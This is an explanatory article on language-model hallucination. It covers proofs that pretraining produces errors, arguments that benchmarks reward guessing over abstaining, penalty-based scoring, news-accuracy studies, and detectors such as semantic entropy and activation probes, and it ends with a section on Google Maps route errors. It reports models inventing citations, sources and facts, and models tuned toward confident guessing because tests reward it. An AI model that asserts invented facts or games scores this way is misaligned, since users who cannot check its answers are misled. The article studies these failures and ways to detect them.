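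The paper, a preprint from September 2025, explains in two steps why models so often guess rather than abstain. A model trained to imitate text will get some facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Developers could then teach the model to abstain, but the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

### Telling true statements from false ones

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. The result, called a base model, assigns a probability to any piece of text. The collection has no labels that mark statements as true or false.

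The authors compare writing true statements with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the authors assume to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any base model can serve as the judge. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods in all, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The paper proves that

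error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test statements that the model classifies wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures calibration at a single threshold, as the gap between how often the model produces statements it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those statements occur in the training text.

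To follow the proof, suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the falsehoods and wrongly rejects 30% of the true statements. The model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that must be false, because there are too few true statements to fill much of it at such low probabilities. At least about 40% of the output is therefore false. The misjudgement rate is half that, 20%, because true statements and falsehoods each make up half of the test, which explains the factor of 2.

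For birthdays, the correction terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.005. With a δ of 0.02, the error rate in this example is still at least 37%.

The inequality gives only a weak bound when false statements don't greatly outnumber true ones. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is no longer useful, so a separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions. The bound is also weak when δ is large. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated because people seldom write that.

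"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. A base model that imitates text well will therefore produce errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones.

### Birthdays that appear only once

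Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that occur often in the training text. Counting letters also follows a pattern, but some models represent it badly, and a better model can fix the resulting errors. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of eight letters, which may be why it miscounted the Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and gets the right answer.

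Birthdays have no pattern to learn. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, even a perfect model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. We can estimate how often a question will be about such a person with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text states birthdays 100 times, with 80 of the statements about famous people whose birthdays come up repeatedly and 20 about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Turing's method gives a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone whose birthday has not appeared before. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, if the questions are about the same mix of people as the text.

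The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once. They matter because their number indicates how many others the text leaves out.

The exact theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, 364 for birthdays. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. A calibrated model can have an error rate close to s, so with enough data the bound can't be much higher.

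Language models also guess at other facts that follow no pattern. In an example from *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked what "PGGB" stands for. Its suggestions included "Pacific Gas and Electric Company", which doesn't fit the letters, and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist.

The citation for the invented Varghese decision combined both kinds of information. Its format follows a pattern, but a case's name doesn't indicate its starting page in the Federal Reporter, so a model that hasn't learned the page can only make one up.

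### Why tests reward guessing

None of this means a finished chatbot has to hallucinate. Anyone could build a system that never does by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. After pretraining, developers train a model further on how to respond, and they could teach it to say "I don't know" more often.

The second half of the argument is that tests discourage models from saying they do not know. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. On 10,000 questions about birthdays it does not know, a model that always guesses will score about 27 points and give about 9,973 false answers, while a model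 that always abstains will score 0 and give no false answers.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way. The nine include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can fix software bugs. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers that sound right.

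On SimpleQA, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, o4-mini was right about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half for the newer model. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would have put o4-mini first and hidden its higher error rate. Deducting just 0.05 points per wrong answer would have put the newer model ahead.

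The paper proves which behaviour earns the most points, but this doesn't show that tests made today's models guess. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The influence is indirect, because developers prefer models and training methods that score well. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits this account, but that training changed many things at once. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of the same model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and comparing how often they guess.

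### A penalty for wrong answers

The authors propose adding an instruction to each test question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

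For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. At 80% it would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. The preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that must be a slip, because with a penalty of 2 a model would gain points on average by answering whenever it was more than about 67% sure.

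The same 60% confidence leads to different decisions at other thresholds:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Earlier tests of hallucination also had penalties, but they mostly didn't tell the model how large these were. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state how confident the model should be before answering, because no single penalty suits every use. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. If this threshold is unstated, a cautious model will win under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, and developers will argue about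 which penalty is fair. If it is stated, one model can be the best at every threshold.

Stating a confidence threshold in the instructions also makes overconfidence easy to check. Testers can ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. If only 60% of its answers are right at a threshold of 75%, it is overconfident. The paper calls the desired behaviour "behavioural calibration". The model doesn't have to state its probabilities, which would lead to odd sentences such as "I am 1/365 certain of this birthday".

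### Is the argument new, and does it apply to real chatbots?

Some exams have penalized wrong answers for decades, and the observation that exams without penalties reward bluffing is just as old. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes both points. It replies that researchers have already published good tests of hallucination, but that these have little influence next to the many tests that reward guessing. Since a model that abstains when it should will still score badly on most tests, the paper calls for changing the main ones. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the second half of the paper more a claim about how the industry chooses its goals than a discovery about language models.

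A more technical objection is that the theorem describes idealised models. It assumes error-free training text, and the birthday version also assumes that each fact has one correct answer, picked at random, that can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues respond that real text contains errors and states facts in many ways, so they expect real error rates to be higher than their bound. They add that the proof doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular model design.

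That reply works for base models, but the chatbots people use have been trained further, and many can search the web. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, because further training can change their calibration. The paper therefore does not prove that hallucinations are unavoidable, and it explicitly rejects that conclusion. The argument about scoring also applies to these chatbots, because if a search finds nothing useful, guessing still earns more on average than abstaining.

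The framework also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. It does not cover ambiguous questions, such as when someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a correct answer about mobiles.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that penalizing wrong answers doesn't by itself enable a model to identify which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a set of answers of which only 60% are right. At a threshold of 75%, it will answer every question and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Developers can use the score to train against this overconfidence, but the training works only if something inside the model distinguishes likely right answers from likely wrong ones.

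"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it is easier for a model to recognize that it doesn't know an answer than to know the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can say it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. The example supports the claim only in part, because most large models have partial knowledge of most subjects. Still, a model can decline to give a person's birthday without knowing the correct date, as long as it has some sign that it has no reliable one. There is evidence that such signs often exist, and researchers have used it to build detectors.

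*Nature* published a revised version of the preprint in April 2026 under a new title that emphasizes scoring, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The revision includes an experiment, described in *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code. The code puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under different instructions about when to abstain, and estimates how likely it is that the differences in results are due to chance. This goes beyond the preprint's theory, since a model can follow such instructions only if it can estimate its own uncertainty to some degree.

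### Tests that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience*, an independent test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, discourages models from guessing when they are unsure. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Jackson, Keating and colleagues argue in the accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that tests need to measure calibration and abstention as well as right answers.

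When the test came out in November 2025, most models would have done better by declining every question. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original version, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

In Artificial Analysis's results from the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, more than any other model, but ranked third with a net score of 20. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 must have got about 37% wrong. It gave a wrong answer to about 86% of the questions it didn't get right, and abstained or answered partially on the rest.

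In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models got their scores, and how they would do if each wrong answer cost 3 points:

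| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 got more questions right than any other model, but it gave only about three right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 13 for Carbon. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check each answer, though someone who can might prefer Fable 5.1. The last row may be unfair to Fable 5.1, which might abstain more if the instructions set a higher threshold.

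The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right. In the new version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. This number can mislead on its own, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. In the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. That fits the authors' claim that a model can abstain well without knowing much.

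A developer could also raise its scores by training on the questions the company has published, though there is little sign of this. Across 86 models, the average scores on public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points. The main limitation is that the questions are hard and test what a model recalls, so the error rates don't show how often a chatbot is wrong about everyday matters or when it can look things up.

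Penalties for errors appear to be reaching the main rankings, as the paper recommended. Artificial Analysis made its test one of the ten behind version 4.2 of its general index of AI models. Its updated test of legal work gives no credit for a document with a serious hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This is stricter than before, but a model presumably also gets no credit for submitting nothing, so it still loses nothing by trying.

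### Assistants' answers about the news

Chatbots that can search the web still make many errors. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, describes its study with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

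The full report by the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common problem, in 31%, was sourcing, which includes attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Including minor problems, 81% of the answers had some issue, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

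Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the other three were all below 25%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant issues of any kind in about 35% of their answers on average.

These percentages aren't comparable with the results from SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, because an answer about the news can contain a dozen claims and several sources, and one serious fault counts against the whole answer. Some faults also aren't guesses, since an assistant that repeats an outdated article may be reproducing it correctly. But false attribution is the kind of error to expect from the argument about guessing, because a source makes an answer look more complete, and a model that has no suitable source can still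 name a plausible one.

Comparison with an earlier study suggests some improvement. In February 2025 the BBC reported significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about its own news. The comparable figure in the later study was 37%, according to ASIS International. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the organisers called for continued independent monitoring and said they were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

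A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists both an overconfident tone and refusing to answer a legitimate question about the news as faults. A broadcaster that used the proposed scoring rule would have to set the threshold by deciding how many unanswered questions it would accept to avoid one false report.

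## Detecting invented answers from repeated sampling and internal signals

To find signals of when a model should abstain, researchers have examined the variation in its answers to a repeated question and its internal activations while it writes.

Much of this research builds on semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. A University of Oxford team presented it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in June 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a slightly earlier method, SelfCheckGPT (2023), which compares several outputs to look for contradictions.

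### How semantic entropy works

The first step is to put the same question to a model several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Next, a language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Without this step, a model that gave the right answer in ten different wordings would look as uncertain as one that gave ten different answers. The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

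SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The full version calculates p(c) from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the answers, so it works even for chatbots that don't reveal their probabilities. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the system can warn the user, decline to answer or search for more information.

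Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Adam Tauman Kalai got his doctorate. Five answers say Carnegie Mellon, three say Harvard and two say MIT. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten different answers would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

If all ten answers are Harvard, they form a single group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. The method doesn't flag the answer, even though it is wrong (Kalai's doctorate is from Carnegie Mellon). In the first example, the most common answer was right, so flagging it would have been a false alarm. Like the comparison of two Whisper transcripts, semantic entropy detects inconsistent answers rather than errors, though the two often occur together.

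The grouping can also go wrong. The Oxford team asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and it answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The year alone doesn't imply the day, so the method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

### What a detection score of 0.79 means

The Oxford team tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. For each question, a model gave one answer with little randomness, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong, and ten more, which the team used to calculate the entropy.

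The main score, called AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with entropies of 0, 0 and 0.50, and two wrong ones, with entropies of 0.33 and 1.03. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

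These are the averages over the 30 combinations of models and question sets:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after listing alternatives | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was clearly the best of the four, but it still ranked about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of those failures were inevitable, because the models repeated some of the wrong answers every time. The team also inferred that arbitrary errors must be one of the main kinds, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. That inference now looks weaker, because later classifiers have done much better than the one the team tested.

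To test the method on longer texts, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but weren't widely covered elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the team averaged the entropy over the questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, which is roughly what Steven Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT about Varghese. But it took 2,700 extra answers (150 × 6 × 3), or about 130 per biography.

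### Classifiers that read a model's activations

A cheaper approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations that the model computes anyway. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. For each token, a probe computes

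p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the token, w contains a learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the weighted sum plus b into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b is −0.6. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, which σ converts to 0.62, so the probe gives a 62% probability that the token belongs to something invented. A whole name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a false phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

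For training examples, the researchers asked several models for long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then looked up the names, dates and citations on the web and labelled each one as supported or not. The stronger version of the probe also trains small additions to the model itself. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

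| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The simple probe needs almost no extra computation and leaves the model's text unchanged. The stronger version's additions can change the text, so the researchers recommend penalising such changes during training.

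Even a probe that scores 0.90 makes many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, the stronger probe caught about 70% of the invented ones in long answers. If a set of answers contained 1,000 names, 100 of them invented, the probe would catch about 70 of the invented names but also flag about 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make the model abstain. On SimpleQA, the system stopped writing and replied "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed the threshold. Its remaining answers were more often right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for real use. They also note that many errors are false links between real things. For example, a lawyer may cite a real decision for a point it doesn't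 support, and that citation contains no invented name for the probe to detect.

### Is there doubt inside the model?

The probes show that activations can contain evidence of an error even when the answer sounds certain. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites similar research from 2023, which found signs that models encode whether a question is answerable even while inventing an answer.

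It is less clear that the probes detect the model's own uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe attached to one model could detect inventions in another model's text almost as well, typically with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Grounding Probes* (2026) relies entirely on a second "observer" model, which processes the text while a probe reads its activations. This is useful for commercial chatbots, whose activations outsiders can't see. But the observer has no access to the writing model's internal state, so its signal has to come from the text and from what the observer has learned. The study didn't run the same test with probes on the writing models' own activations, so it doesn't show how much extra information those contain.

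Experiments that change a model's activations give more direct evidence. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes declining to answer and is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the default group stayed active because the name was unfamiliar to the model, and Haiku declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the familiar-name and known-answer features suppressed the default group, and Haiku answered basketball. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

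The same mechanism can produce an error without researchers altering the model. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to activate these features, even though the model couldn't reliably name his papers.

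The two findings suggest different problems. When a probe succeeds, the model contains a warning sign that the user doesn't see. In the Karpathy example, the features that should have led to "I don't know" were too weak, so a detector that relied on them might also have missed the error. But the Anthropic evidence covers only a few prompts in one model, and the experiments had to change the features by much more than their natural activity. Strengthening the features for unknown names also didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so they explain only part of its behaviour.

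### Newer models, unfamiliar subjects and long answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The main tests used two models from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. These are the results for four of the detectors on question answering:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.62–0.68 |
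| Semantic entropy | Five sampled answers | 0.59–0.66 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the words of one answer were | 0.67–0.76 |
| SAPLMA | A classifier trained on activations | 0.74–0.81 |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the Oxford tests. Li and colleagues used five sampled answers instead of ten, and their questions included multiple choice and reading comprehension, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that the 0.79 score will hold for another model or task. No type of detector was best in every test, and on summaries none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70.

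Methods that sample repeatedly also consistently required the most computation. Besides generating extra answers, semantic entropy compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. For ten answers, that takes 18 comparisons if they all mean the same and up to 90 if they all differ. Perplexity and activation classifiers need only the answer the model has already given.

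The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally didn't work on new tasks, though they transferred better between similar ones.

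Obeso and colleagues had more success, since their probes also worked on medical answers and mathematics that weren't in the training data. Their training examples covered many subjects, which may explain part of the difference. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. A company should therefore test a probe on the kinds of text its own chatbot produces.

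Long answers also cause a problem for semantic entropy, because one false claim can lead naturally to another. If a biography falsely says that someone studied at Harvard, a sentence about their student years in Massachusetts follows easily. Chakrabarti tested this with four Qwen3 models in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026). Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series. The follow-on claims were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 versus 2,858). This is a single-author preprint about fairly small models, but the result makes sense, since repeated samples that continue from the same false premise can agree with each other.

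### Detectors that benefited from bad grading

To score a detector, researchers first have to decide which answers are wrong. Many earlier studies did this with ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A common version finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. It then combines precision P, the share of the answer's words in that series, with recall R, the share of the reference's words:

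ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of its six words matches, so P is 1/6 and R is 1, and the score is about 0.29. With the usual threshold of 0.3, the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

Long answers therefore tend to fail, and a detector that responds only to length will score well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded the answers with GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human judges much better than ROUGE did on a sample of 200. With the new grades, the AUROC of perplexity for the Mistral model on real Google questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584, little better than chance. The paper reports a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% relative to the original score.

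Semantic entropy was less affected. Its average fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama. The criticism also applies less to the Oxford study's main results, because GPT-4 graded those answers by meaning.

Answer length remained a surprisingly good detector even with the better grading. When the prompts included five example answers, the average length of a model's sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, the scores were closer, at 0.713 and 0.732. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length is informative, but a detector that beats it only slightly may not justify generating ten extra answers per question. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, so its scores don't measure only how well detectors find invented answers.

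### Checking against an outside source

None of these signals involves checking the answer against a record of the facts. Asking another language model to judge the answer may not involve this either if that model relies only on its training. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models as judges of real conversations between users and chatbots and found them still too unreliable to use this way without further preparation.

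External fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore split a text into individual claims, search for evidence on each and judge whether the evidence supports it. This can catch the errors that semantic entropy misses. Even if a model gives Harvard as the answer ten times out of ten, a search that finds Kalai's dissertation will show that he studied at Carnegie Mellon.

According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can contain tens of claims, and checking each one may take several searches and calls to a language model. That is too slow for checking text as a chatbot writes it.

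Searching also produces errors. To test the method that labelled their training data, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 false details into 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude with web search found 729 of them (80.6%), but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. These passages should have been fairly easy to check, because Wikipedia covers their subjects.

Many claims have no accessible source. A web search can't establish what a patient said in a consultation after the company has deleted the recording, or confirm a support rule that a company never published. The system then needs a rule for handling claims without evidence. Obeso and colleagues counted them as hallucinated, which makes sense for a famous court case but would flag many true statements about obscure people.

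Running a probe first and searching only for the items it flags would require fewer searches. In the example with 1,000 names, the probe flags 160, including 70 of the 100 invented ones. If the search performs as it did on the Wikipedia passages and errs independently of the probe, it will correctly reject about 56 of the invented names and wrongly reject about 14 real ones. Searching for all 1,000 would catch about 81 invented names but wrongly reject about 142 real ones.

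The combination therefore avoids most of the searches and most of the false alarms, but it lets through 44 invented names instead of 19. In practice, the two stages probably wouldn't err independently, because the probe learned from labels that the same kind of search produced. Where the search regularly mistakes obscure real people for invented ones, the probe may have learned to make the same mistake.

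## Google Maps: a missing closure and a false one

According to a lawsuit, Google Maps directed a man in North Carolina over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. In September 2026 it made the opposite error and showed the A9, one of Scotland's main roads, as closed for a weekend when it was open. Such errors should be easier to catch than a chatbot's mistake about an obscure person, because drivers compare the map with the road every day.

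Both errors were silent because drivers saw an ordinary route with no warning that it might be wrong. The app failed to mark the impassable bridge as closed and wrongly showed the A9 as closed.

### How a program chooses a route

A route-finding program represents the road network as points joined by links. The points are junctions and addresses, and each link is a stretch of road with a travel time. The program searches for the chain of links from the start to the destination with the lowest total travel time.

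Suppose a driver wants to get home from a party, and the network has only four links:

| Link | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Party to creek | 1 |
| Creek to home, over the bridge | 3 |
| Party to main road | 5 |
| Main road to home | 4 |

The bridge route takes 4 minutes and the way round takes 9. A program can find the faster one with a method that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The method always continues from the point the driver can reach soonest. From the party, the driver can reach the creek in 1 minute and the main road in 5, so the program continues from the creek and finds a 4-minute route home. Just getting to the main road takes 5 minutes, so no route that way can be faster, and the program stops. Real networks have millions of links, so navigation services need quicker methods, but these also add up travel times and look for the lowest total.

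A closure removes a link from the network. If somebody records that the bridge has collapsed, the program picks the 9-minute route. If nobody does, the bridge remains a 3-minute link, and the program returns a route across it. Checking the calculation wouldn't reveal the error, because the error is in the data.

The OECD's *Google Maps AI Glitch Removes Major Highway Segment* (2022), an AI-generated summary of news reports, reports that part of the Dutch A2 motorway between Utrecht and Amsterdam disappeared from Google's routes in one direction. Drivers ended up on slow local roads until Google fixed the error.

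A program could also allow for doubt. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bridge is impassable, and a driver who finds it so loses an extra 120 minutes. The expected cost of the bridge route, in minutes, is

4 + 0.05 × 120 = 10

That is more than 9, so the way round is now better. The two routes are equally good when the chance that the bridge is impassable is 5/120, or about 4.2%. If the driver could die, and we treat a death as equivalent to losing a million minutes, the way round is better whenever that chance is above 1 in 200,000.

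This example illustrates the principle, not Google's method. A program that worked this way would need a probability for each road, and a map that records roads only as open or closed doesn't have one.

### What Google has published about its data

In *Google Maps 101* (2020), Johann Lau, a product manager at Google, describes how the app chooses routes. It combines the speeds of phones on the road with past traffic patterns to predict how long each road will take. It is less likely to recommend unpaved or muddy roads, and it takes into account that a motorway is often more efficient than a smaller road with many stops. Local governments supply information on speed limits, tolls and restrictions, while drivers report closures, crashes and objects on the road. Lau does not explain what happens when these sources disagree.

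Lau also writes that Google predicted arrival times accurately for over 97% of trips. This figure doesn't measure whether the route made sense, so a trip with a pointless detour presumably counts as accurate if the driver arrives at the predicted time.

Roads with little traffic are harder to monitor. Google relies more on past patterns where it has few live signals, according to *Data foundation*, a page about its traffic data for road authorities. It can use these patterns to help predict a rush hour, but not to detect that a bridge collapsed the night before.

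Google relies on partners, such as governments and businesses, and on users' reports of problems for the map itself. Its help page, *Report wrong directions in Google Maps*, says that people can report wrong directions only on a computer, and only in some countries. Drivers can report a crash or closure on the road, but to report wrong directions, they have to remember the faulty step until they are at a computer, then find the same route again and flag the step.

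### The collapsed bridge in Hickory

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson, a medical device salesman, was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. His Jeep went off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed in 2013 and had never been repaired. The Jeep fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, where he drowned. Paxson was 47 and had recently moved to Hickory from Florida with his family, according to PhoneArena's *Family sues Google and others*.

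In September 2023 the family sued Google for negligence, along with several property management companies that it considers responsible for the bridge and the land next to it. WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023), which carries an Associated Press report, makes it possible to separate what the authorities found from what the family alleges:

| Statement | Source |
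|---|---|
| There were no barriers or warning signs | State troopers who found Paxson |
| No state or local authority maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company had dissolved | State Patrol |
| Google Maps directed Paxson over the bridge | Lawsuit |
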